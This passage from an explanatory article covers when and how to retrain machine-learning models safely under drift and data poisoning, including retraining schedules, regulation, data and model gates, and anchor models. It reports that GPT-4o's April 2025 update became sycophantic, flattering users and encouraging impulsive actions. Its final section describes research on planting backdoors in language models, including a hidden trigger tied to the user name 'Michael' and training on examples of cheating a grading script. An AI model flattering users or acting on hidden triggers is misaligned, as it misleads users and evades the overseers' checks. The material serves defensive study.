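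The triggers did badly mainly because they used their budgets too early or used too little of them. The error-threshold policy reacted to random fluctuations and used 66% to 77% of its budget before the drift started. ADWIN, which tends to miss gradual drift, used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift and ended up only five points more accurate than never retraining.

Some features of the experiment favoured the fixed schedule. The drift always began halfway through, when the schedule still had about half its retrainings left. Dasari also tuned the triggers only on abrupt drift. An operator without a strict budget would lose less from false alarms, although each would still cost money and let in new data.

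The fixed schedule also came first on two real datasets. Its average accuracy was 0.844 on network intrusions, compared with 0.758 for the error threshold and 0.712 for ADWIN. On loan defaults the averages were 0.704, 0.667 and 0.692, in the same order. Dasari could build only three different streams from each dataset, so these results are weaker evidence than those from the artificial data.

When the delay before a new model took effect rose from 11 cases to 520, accuracy under the fixed schedule fell by less than one percentage point with abrupt and gradual drift, and by about five points with recurring drift. Verifying data before releasing a model would cause the same kind of delay, so it should reduce accuracy only slightly where drift is slow.

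The delay has to be shorter than the interval between retrainings. Dasari's simulator could not start a retraining while another was in progress. With a retraining due every 500 cases and a delay of 520, it skipped every other one and ran only about 10 of the 20 retrainings budgeted. Similarly, a weekly schedule becomes fortnightly if an operator handles one retraining at a time and needs eight days to train and check each model.

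### When the inputs shift but the model still works

A change in the inputs is an especially poor reason to retrain automatically. Dasari considered using a public dataset of 590,000 card transactions, some fraudulent. Between its first and second halves, 190 of the 428 features shifted significantly. Yet the model's performance did not consistently fall, so Dasari left the dataset out of the main experiments.

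The amount of data may partly explain this. If the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests used every transaction, a gap of about half a percentage point between the two distributions was enough to count as significant. Many of the 190 shifts may have been real but too small to matter, or the model may not have relied on those features. Retraining after every such alarm would have used resources without reliably improving the model.

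Dasari rejected two more of the five real datasets considered, one because the task was too easy and one because its data did not allow repeated comparisons. The remaining two had passed a test for drift that harms the model. The experiments therefore show how to respond to harmful drift, but may overstate how much a typical operator gains from retraining.

### Updating on every sample

The largest effect in Dasari's experiments came from whether the model adjusted its parameters slightly after every labelled case, in addition to any full retraining. In the half of the comparisons where it did, the choice of retraining policy hardly mattered. On the artificial streams, average accuracy was between 0.771 and 0.774 for all four policies, including never retraining. None of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice.

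Dasari therefore advises operators to invest in these small updates before they try to improve their triggers. The advice is based on tests whose conditions many systems do not meet. The models were linear, and larger neural networks may behave differently. The correct label also arrived immediately after each prediction, while a bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower repays. The tests also included no deliberately false labels.

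If users can supply false labels, the advice reverses. Suppose a filter keeps an estimate p of the chance that mail from a certain pharmacy is spam, and updates it after every report:

new p = p + 0.01(y − p)

Here y is 1 for a report of spam and 0 for a report of "not spam". If p starts at 90%, then 59 false "not spam" reports in a row push it below 50%, and the filter starts delivering the pharmacy's mail. Suppose instead that the operator calculates p once a month from all the labels, and that 900 of 1,000 honestly labelled messages from the pharmacy were spam. The same 59 reports would then lower p only to 85%.

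The filter that updates on every report gives the newest labels the most weight, so it follows drift well, but a short burst of false reports can also take it over. Later honest reports would repair the damage quickly, but a spammer could repeat the burst just before each new campaign. The operator would have no time to check a report before it changed the model, and no separate new version to test.

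An operator who accepts labels only from specialists can still update the model on every sample. The updates will be fewer and arrive more slowly, so the model probably won't follow drift as closely as Dasari's did.

### Retraining as a decision under uncertainty

Fixed schedules take no account of how the model is performing, and drift detectors take no account of what retraining costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the choice as a decision under uncertainty that has to weigh both. Over T periods, the cost they try to minimise is

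cost = eN(αR + Σ pₜ)

where N is the number of predictions per period, e the cost of a mistake, R the number of retrainings, and pₜ the error rate in period t of whichever model is then in service. If one retraining costs c, then α = c/(eN). An α of 0.5 means that one retraining costs half as much as a period in which every prediction is wrong.

They also prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the best possible plan:

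R ≤ T − √(α/L)

L is the most that training on one more period's data can change the error rate. Suppose an operator plans eight periods ahead and L is two percentage points. With α = 0.9, the limit on the number of retrainings is 1.3, so the operator should retrain at most once. With α = 0.1, the limit is 5.8, so five retrainings could be worthwhile. If the limit is below one, the operator should not retrain. The limit doesn't determine when to retrain, but it can quickly rule out a schedule with far too many retrainings.

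Regol and colleagues choose retraining dates by forecasting error rates. They record how earlier models performed on data from later periods, then fit a simple regression to predict how the current model and future models will perform. Since these forecasts are uncertain, the method estimates a range of possible total costs for retraining now and for waiting. It compares the 95th percentile of each range and chooses the option with the lower value, which makes it less likely to retrain when the improvement is uncertain.

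The method had the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, which concerned flight delays, an older method that also considers costs did slightly better. The results for predicting electricity prices show why a drift detector alone is not enough:

| Policy | Average retrainings when costly (α = 0.9) | Average retrainings when cheap (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 1.0 |
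| Forecasting method | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Best plan in hindsight | 0.0 | 5.6 |

ADWIN retrained about once whether retraining was costly or cheap, which was too often in the first case and too rarely in the second. The forecasting method adapted to the cost, but still retrained too rarely when retraining was cheap, with an average accuracy of 75% compared with 83% for the best plan.

The formula has no term for poisoned data. An operator can account for it by adding the expected harm from an unverified retraining to the retraining cost c, which raises α and leads to fewer retrainings. In the earlier example, c would rise from $200 to $800, and α would be four times as large.

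False labels cause a more serious problem, because the forecasts depend on measured error rates. Suppose the operator of the toy filter measures errors against the latest month of user reports:

| Version | Error rate according to user reports | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| After five skewed retrainings | 28.3% | 36.1% |

The skewed version seems better because it has learned to match the false reports. A forecasting method given these figures would count the five retrainings as a success and might well recommend more. An error-threshold trigger would also fail, because false reports would raise the original filter's measured error rate and set off a retraining on those same reports. Operators therefore need verified labels to decide when to retrain, as well as to train the model.

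### How verification capacity limits the schedule

How often a team can test the filter depends on how fast it can verify labels. Suppose a team of specialists can verify 2,000 randomly chosen messages a week, and the filter's normal error rate is 5%. The sample sizes calculated earlier then determine how often the team can run a test with an 80% chance of detecting a given rise in that rate.

| Rise in error rate | Verified cases needed | Time if all cases go to testing | Time if half go to training |
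|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7% | 1,030 | About half a week | About a week |
| 5% to 6% | 3,930 | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 5% to 5.5% | 15,300 | About 8 weeks | About 15 weeks |

The team can test for a two-point rise every week and have 970 cases left over. But it can test for a half-point rise only about once every eight weeks, and only if it keeps all the verified cases out of the training data. If the team retrains the filter every week, about eight versions will go into service between half-point tests.

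The weekly and eight-weekly tests can share cases, because the team can run the current version on messages it verified weeks ago. Suppose skew adds 0.1 percentage points of error each week, raising the error rate from 5% to 5.8% after eight weeks. That week's test of 1,030 cases has only a 23% chance of detecting the increase. If the team runs the same version on all 16,000 cases verified over the eight weeks, the chance is about 99%. This works only if the team compares the result with the original 5% and the older messages still resemble current mail.

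Weekly tests at the 5% level would also raise two or three false alarms a year, about half of them for an apparent improvement. A team that investigates each alarm by labelling more messages has to set aside capacity for that too.

### Verifying every update, some updates, or at intervals

The NSA guidance calls verification and validation necessary each time new data or user feedback enters the model, and recommends cleaning the training data before every training run. It doesn't set a standard interval for checking a model for drift, because the right interval depends on the application. For high-stakes uses such as healthcare, it recommends monitoring performance continuously and analysing the inputs directly.

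The safest approach is to fully check every update on verified data. This suits models that are retrained a few times a year or whose mistakes can injure people. For a filter that is retrained every week, the specialists would become the bottleneck. A full weekly check would also miss small steps, because one week's labels are too few to reveal a half-point rise.

Operators can save labelling effort by fully checking only the riskier updates, such as those that contain many reports from new accounts or that change many of the filter's decisions. But an attacker can try to keep every update just below the threshold for a full check. To prevent this, the operator should measure the change from an anchor model, an older version that has passed a full check, instead of from last week's version. Random checks also help. If the operator fully checks a random 20% of the low-risk updates, there is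 an 89% chance of checking at least one update in an attack spread over ten of them.

The operator can also let the model update freely and reset it at regular intervals. Each reset goes back to the last verified baseline and retrains it with verified data collected since then. If skew adds 0.1 points of error a week, a reset every eight weeks limits the total to 0.8 points, while a year without resets would allow 5.2. However, the model loses whatever it learned from honest but unverified data, and the attacker can start again the next day. Resets also use verified cases for training, so the half-point test takes longer.

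For a model that learns from its users, it is probably best to require every retrained version to pass a check on some verified data, and to vary how thorough that check is. In the example, each weekly version would have to pass the test for a two-point rise. Every eight weeks, the operator would also run the half-point test, comparing the current version with the anchor model. If the current version passed, it would become the new baseline. Otherwise, the operator would reset to the old one. As with a monitor's reference window, the operator should keep the original 5% as the standard even when the baseline changes. This recommendation rests on the arithmetic above, since neither Dasari nor Regol and colleagues included an attacker in their experiments.

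If the operator can't verify anything in a given week, it is usually better to skip that week's retraining, unless the model faces fast-changing adversaries. As with a short freeze after an alarm, the delay does little damage, and the next retraining can include the skipped data once someone has checked it.

### What regulators ask

Regulation can raise the cost of retraining models in medical devices. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If every retraining needed its own submission, the best interval between retrainings could be very long, and models would become outdated.

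A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), whose recommendations do not bind manufacturers.

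Under the FDA's December 2024 edition of the guidance, a plan should state how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, which could be once a year or less, or continuously. It should also state whether the updates will be automatic or involve people, and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or an observed drift. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists update frequency and the choice between automatic and manual updates among the contents of a plan under the August 2025 version too.

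Two of the recommendations directly help against gradual skew. The manufacturer should keep test data separate from training data. It should also compare each modified device with both the last modified version and the original, which then works like an anchor model. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record it and not release the change. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, but notes that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what an update may change.

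Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices were not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these loops as one source of distribution shift, alongside ordinary causes such as a new X-ray machine.

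In the toy filter, this rule would cover spam that the filter lets through and later learns from as legitimate mail. False reports from a spammer fit better under Article 15's separate paragraph on cybersecurity, which requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data. Neither paragraph sets a retraining frequency or a number of cases to verify, so providers have to justify their own schedules.

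These obligations do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include AI used to assess credit, like the bank's model in OWASP's example. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, Article 15 applies from 2 August 2028.

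## Gating each retraining on data and on the model

An operator has two chances to stop skew in every retraining, before new data enter the training set and before the new model goes into service. A gate is a test at either point. The data gate removes suspicious examples, and the model gate measures the combined effect of the examples that got through. Gradual skew comes from many examples that each look nearly harmless, so a data gate alone is unlikely to stop it.

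### Limiting what each contributor can add

The easiest data check only counts contributions. Bursztein advises operators to prevent a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. They can cap the number of examples per contributor, or give a contributor less weight as the number of reports grows.

Suppose users send 100,000 reports in a month, including 50 false ones from each of a spammer's 200 accounts. Those 10,000 false reports make up 10% of the total. If the operator keeps at most five reports per account, only 1,000 of them remain. As long as honest users stay within the cap, all 90,000 of their reports remain, and the spammer's share falls to about 1.1%.

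Decaying weights have a similar effect without a sharp cutoff. If an account's first report counts fully, its second as half a report, its third as a third and so on, 50 reports together count as about 4.5 full reports. A conscientious user's eighth report still has some influence.

Both methods rely on accounts being hard to get. With a cap of five, the spammer needs 2,000 accounts instead of 200 to regain a 10% share. Bursztein notes that such limits encourage attackers to create fake accounts, and that underground forums routinely sell accounts and IP addresses. A cap therefore makes the attack more expensive, but a well-funded spammer can still afford it.

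A cap on the total can also leave an attacker with a large share of the labels for one sender, as with the votes on a small company. If all 1,000 remaining false reports concern one pharmacy, and honest users sent only 300 reports about it, the spammer still supplies 77% of the labels for that pharmacy's mail. Wherever a few new accounts supply most of the labels for a sender, the operator should have specialists label the messages.

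Counting messages can be misleading too. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described an attack on SpamBayes in which each attack message contained tens of thousands of words. In one version, 204 attack messages made up 2% of the training messages but contained 6.4 times as many words as the original dataset. Limiting the length of each training example would have removed most of that advantage.

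### Testing new data on a trial model

The same 2008 work introduced a check called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how much harm a message does before the filter learns from it. For each new message, the procedure is:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing pool.
2. Train one small filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
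3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the validation messages.
4. Repeat with four more random draws and average the results.
5. Leave the new message out of the real training set if the average harm is too large.

The trial filters are deliberately tiny. One message among 21 can visibly change a filter, whereas its effect would be lost among 10,000.

Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on seven versions of the attack and on 120 ordinary spam messages. It caught every attack message and flagged no ordinary ones. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the trial filter delivered by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful ordinary spam reduced that number by 4.4, so any threshold between those two figures separated the two groups.

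RONI is also weak against subtle attacks. Ordinary spam can reduce the number of correct decisions by up to 4.4, so an attack message that reduces it by two or three looks normal, and a patient attacker can send many of them.

RONI also failed against what Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack, which tries to block one particular future message. For example, a dishonest contractor might send a company spam containing the names of rival bidders, so that the company's filter blocks their bids. Testing on validation messages doesn't detect the attack, because the rivals' bids haven't arrived yet and nothing in the pool resembles them. In an experiment without RONI, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's decision in 60% of cases.

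RONI therefore assumes that a harmful example does noticeable damage by itself, and that the damage shows up on cases the operator already holds. It also needs correct validation labels, which the golden set can supply. An operator could test all the reports from one account as a batch to make false reports easier to detect. Five pill advertisements labelled as legitimate will change a small trial filter more than one will, and the test can detect the change if the validation set contains correctly labelled pill advertisements.

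The computation required limits the method to simple models. Running five trials for each of 100,000 reports takes at least 500,000 trainings, which is feasible for a filter that learns from 20 messages but not for a large neural network.

### Requiring several filters to agree

Another approach is to train several models on different features and accept an example only if they all agree on its label. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) tested this on the kind of feed that antivirus companies use to retrain their detectors. They cite an estimate that about 560,000 new malware samples appear every day, far too many for people to check.

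The simulated attacker added material from harmless programs to malicious ones, without changing what the malicious programs did. Some additions were entries in the import table, which lists the outside functions a program uses, and others were whole sections of a file. The attacker couldn't see the real detector, so they tested the altered files on a substitute trained on public data.

The gate consisted of three models that the defender had trained on a separate part of the data:

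| What the model examines | Poisoned files stopped | Harmless files it mistakes for malware |
|---|---|---|
| Byte frequencies | 25.0% | 17.6% |
| Text strings and libraries | 18.4% | 7.6% |
| File structure | 94.2% | 4.8% |

Together the three stopped 95.6% of the poisoned files and kept 84.5% of the clean data. The structural model accounted for nearly all of the detections, and the other two raised the detection rate by only 1.4 percentage points. They would help more against an attack that did not change the file structure.

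Losing 15.5% of clean data is a serious drawback. Suppose a feed delivers 100,000 files a day and 1% of them are poisoned. The gate would stop 956 of the 1,000 poisoned files and reduce the poisoned share of the accepted data to about 0.05%. But it would also reject around 15,300 clean files, which would make up 94% of all rejected files. If those clean files are mostly new or unusual software, the detector will be slow to learn about real changes. Someone should label at least a random sample of the rejected files.

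The 95.6% applies to the most heavily altered files, which had eight additions of each kind. When the defender wrongly labelled the poisoned files as harmless, the lightest alteration, which added just two import entries, did the most harm. It reduced the share of malware detected from 94.7% to 86.0%, while the heavier alterations reduced it only to between 93.0% and 93.5%. According to Dolejš and colleagues, the structural model also detects import changes well, but the 95.6% doesn't measure how well the gate stops the most damaging attack.

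Resetting the detector's threshold on verified files might recover much of the performance lost in that attack. Its AUC stayed at about 0.992 and its false positive rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9%, so it still ranked files almost as well as before but flagged fewer as malicious. When the defender labelled the poisoned files correctly, performance remained stable, so the wrong labels caused the damage.

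This kind of gate assumes that an attacker can't fool all the models at once and that the models themselves remain unpoisoned. If the operator retrains the models on data they accepted, they can drift along with the attack, as the Abilene detector did. The experiment couldn't show this drift because it used 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning. Dolejš and colleagues leave repeated poisoning for future work.

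### Comparing new data with verified examples

Once experts have confirmed that a few examples are poisoned, SAGE (Han and colleagues) searches for others like them. It addresses attacks that change an image slightly and leave its label correct, so checking the labels would not help.

SAGE first trains a network on a separate image collection to place similar images close together. It then compares every new image with a small verified set. If sᵢ is the new image's similarity to verified example i, and gᵢ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, the estimated probability that the image is poisoned is

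Σ gᵢ exp(τsᵢ) / Σ exp(τsᵢ)

The setting τ controls how strongly the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5.

The standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. Suppose τ is 10 and a new image has a similarity of 0.5 to every clean example. If its similarity to both poisoned examples is 0.8, the estimated probability that it is poisoned is 67%, and SAGE removes it. If that similarity is 0.6, the probability is 21% and the image stays.

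Han and colleagues tested three "triggerless" attacks at three strengths. These attacks make a model misclassify one chosen image without any trigger. Each attack placed 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, and SAGE found at least 480 of them on average in every setting. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. Between 35% and 51% of the images SAGE removed were clean, but the loss was small because SAGE removed no more than 2% of the training set.

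Results were weaker in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes instead of ten, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned images, though this was enough to reduce the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. SAGE reduced the success rates of four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 from around 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. It also removed about ten times as many clean images when Han and colleagues drew its clean examples at random instead of evenly across the classes.

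SAGE relies on the verified labels being right and on the poisoned examples resembling each other. An attacker could make the poisoned examples more varied, though this would probably make them less effective. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against more varied examples or with a verified set that contained mistakes.

Finding the first two poisoned examples may be the hardest part. If 1% of images are poisoned, an inspector who recognised all of them would need to check about 200 random images to find two. The professional annotators in the Meta-Sift study missed over 86% of this kind of poison, and an inspector with that miss rate would need to check more than 1,400. SAGE is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators already have confirmed examples. A mail operator who has identified one false campaign could use the same idea to look for related messages, although Han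 and colleagues tested only images.

### Testing the new model

The model gate first tests each new version on the golden set. The version must stay within fixed limits on its overall error rate, and on its false positive and false negative rates for each group of users and type of content. The operator should set these limits before seeing the results, because a small failure is easy to excuse when a new version is otherwise better. The FDA asks for predefined acceptance criteria in change control plans for medical devices, and says that test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. For a spam filter, this could mean testing on mail from organisations whose reports the filter never learns from.

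Next, the operator can compare the new version with the one in service. Bursztein suggests several ways to do this. In a dark launch, both versions process the same live traffic, but only the old one's decisions take effect. In a backtest, the new version processes stored traffic. In an A/B test, it makes real decisions for a small fraction of users.

A dark launch makes expert labels go much further, because the experts need to look only at messages on which the versions disagree. Suppose two filters process a million messages and disagree on 6,000. On all the others they are either both right or both wrong, so those messages can't affect the difference between their error rates. Experts label a random 400 of the 6,000, and find that the new filter is wrong on 260 and the old one on 140. The new filter then makes an estimated

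6,000 × (260 − 140) / 400 = 1,800

more errors than the old one, which raises the error rate by 0.18 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.24 points. By the earlier calculation, detecting even a half-point rise with randomly chosen messages would take 15,300 labels. The method doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions share, so it can't replace the golden set.

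If the new version passes, the operator can release it in stages, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. If the new version wrongly blocks an extra 5% of a million weekly messages, a week at the 1% stage causes 500 extra errors instead of the 50,000 that a full release would cause. Staged release protects well against sudden failures like this but does little against slow skew, because an extra tenth of a percentage point of error is unlikely to produce noticeable complaints at any stage.

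### Why the previous version is a poor yardstick

Small losses add up if each version only has to be nearly as good as the one before. Suppose a gate permits a loss of 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, and an attacker makes every weekly update exactly that much worse. After 26 weeks, accuracy has fallen by 10.4 points without a single failed test. A limit of one point measured against an anchor model stops the attack in the third week:

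| Update | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the anchor | Limit of 1 point against the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Passes |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Passes |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Fails |

Drug regulators know this problem as bio-creep. A new drug can win approval by being not much worse than an existing one, and after several rounds of this, the latest drug may be considerably worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same effect in medical AI. They call a new model f′ an acceptable replacement for f if, for every performance measure m and its permitted loss ε,

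m(f′) ≥ m(f) − ε

and if f′ is better than f on at least one measure. The second condition is meant to ensure that updates bring some benefit, but skew can satisfy it easily. In the toy spam filter, each skewed update delivers more spam and also blocks less legitimate mail, so one measure always improves.

Suppose the toy filter trains on ten months of mail instead of five, which halves the monthly growth in false labels to 4 percentage points. An update passes if it loses no more than 5 points on either measure. If each update is compared with the previous version, the first seven all pass, and the share of spam that reaches inboxes rises from 25% to 48%. If each update is compared with the original filter, the third fails because it would let 32% of spam through.

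Feng and colleagues examined both comparisons as simple approval policies. Comparing with the current model encourages improvement but allows creep, while comparing only with the first approved model prevents a long slide below the original standard but lets later versions lose all the progress made since. For example, if honest retraining has reduced a filter's error rate from 5% to 3%, a later version with a 5% error rate would still pass. An operator can avoid both problems by testing against both versions and choosing a new anchor after a thorough check confirms an improvement.

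Under both policies, the risk of approving at least one unacceptable model grows with repeated testing, just as the risk of a false alarm does in monitoring. Feng and colleagues designed policies that limit such errors over the whole series of tests. In simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under the simple policies, while the new ones controlled it without rejecting many more useful updates. Feng and colleagues assumed that the patient population stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees fail when the data shift, and develops approval policies for that case.

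The burden of proof also matters a great deal. A gate can release each version unless the tests clearly show a loss of more than one point, or block it unless they clearly show a smaller loss. The table compares these rules for an anchor with a known error rate of 5%, using 3,930 verified cases and one-sided tests at the 5% level.

| True rise in error since the anchor | Released unless the loss is clearly above 1 point | Released only if the loss is clearly below 1 point |
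|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Nearly 100% | 88% |
| 0.4 points | Nearly 100% | 51% |
| 0.8 points | 99% | 15% |
| 1.2 points | 88% | 2% |

The first rule lets through most versions that exceed the limit. The second stops nearly all of them, but also blocks about one in eight versions that are no worse than the anchor. Blocking those versions is usually acceptable for a weekly spam filter, since the old version can stay in service while experts label more cases. A smaller test set makes the gate more lenient under the first rule, so an operator with few labels would release more bad versions.

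An anchor model gets worse at classifying current mail as it ages, which can hide skew. Suppose the anchor's error rate has risen from 5% to 8% because spammers have changed their methods. A new version with an error rate of 7.5% looks like an improvement, even if a version trained on honest data would have achieved 5.5%. The operator therefore also needs an absolute limit on the error rate, and can occasionally train a comparison model on verified data alone.

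US law uses a kind of anchor for medical devices. Many reach the market because the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the FDA says the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. A series of small permitted changes to the existing device therefore can't lower the standard for the new one.

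### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. No attacker was involved, but the case is useful for anyone designing a model gate because the update had passed most of OpenAI's checks.

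OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update was trained. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

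The release process had several parts, with different results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of abilities and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI trusted the good test results over the experts' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it.

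The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Having an earlier version ready kept the incident short, but the exposure was still large because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

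The A/B test was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that the update had trained the model to earn. The model was likely to score well whether its answers had become more helpful or just more flattering. The toy filter has the same problem when its operator measures errors against user reports, because the skewed version then looks better than the original. A gate needs at least one measure that training does not optimise, such as expert judgements of how the model responds when a user is confidently wrong.

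The case also shows that several changes can each pass testing separately and still cause harm in combination, so the final test has to cover the complete update.

OpenAI said it would block a release over behavioural problems, such as hallucination, deception or flaws in personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates, better automated tests, and release notes that explain known limitations. In its first account, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

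These accounts come from OpenAI, the company that made the mistake, and they don't include figures for the size of the shift or how much each change contributed. They are better evidence about the release process, where OpenAI admits it overruled a warning, than about the exact cause of the shift.

### Whether clean data cures skew

An operator who suspects that some poisoned data got through might try to dilute it with clean data. This works in the toy filter, where the boundary depends on the share of spam with false labels. In other models, adding clean data can make the problem worse.

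In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect by themselves could create a backdoor once the researchers added clean ones. One experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. The researchers then added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 and counted how often the network read them as 7.

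| Clean images added | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s read as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 images of 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

Without the added images, the patch and the digits 0 to 4 always appear together, so the network could associate the label 7 with either. Clean images of 0 to 4 show that those digits are not 7s, so the network learns to associate the label with the patch, and applies this to digits that were never poisoned.

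Language models showed the same effect. Clarke and colleagues told one model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training also included 100,000 clean lists for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Such lists can apparently carry traces of the model that wrote them, an effect known as subliminal learning.

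In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on simple tasks after being told that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on 970 of these examples, a model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same instruction. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction the rate was 4.5%, about the same as for the untrained model, so a test without the special instruction would have missed the change.

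Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

L is the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, and n꜀ is the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for data that match it except for the trigger. The constant a describes how strongly training resists associating the trait with the task, and c describes how strongly it resists associating the trait with the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 5,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. Unrelated clean data do not change L in the formula.

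A spam filter could have a similar weakness. Suppose false reports mark one pharmacy's advertisements as legitimate, and the operator adds correctly labelled pill advertisements from other senders. The filter may learn that pill advertisements are spam unless they mention that pharmacy. The added data would repair the general boundary but leave the attacker's exception in place or strengthen it. A safer repair is to add correctly labelled messages from the pharmacy itself, which contradict the false reports. The experiments used digits, not spam, but their results suggest that the choice of clean data matters more than the amount.

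The effect required a feature present in every poisoned example and no clean ones, and usually at least a few hundred poisoned examples. The language models were small (about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters), and the researchers constructed the poison themselves. In the German experiment, the effect disappeared when they used a simpler training algorithm.

Other studies have found that clean data help. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in a misaligned model. These findings can both be true, as Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless data suppressed misbehaviour on ordinary prompts but not on prompts that resembled the original training. Operators should therefore also test a repaired model with prompts or messages that share features with the suspicious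 data.

Screening each example for harmful content is not enough either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

These results weaken the case for any data gate that judges a batch in isolation. A batch can pass a RONI trial with 20 other messages and still do harm in the full training set, where it is combined with a different mix of clean data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source, such as distinctive templates or tags, before mixing data from several sources, but they haven't tested this. Until someone does, the more dependable check is to train the new version on the complete mixture and run the model gate on the result, with test cases that contain the names, senders and formats specific to each source.
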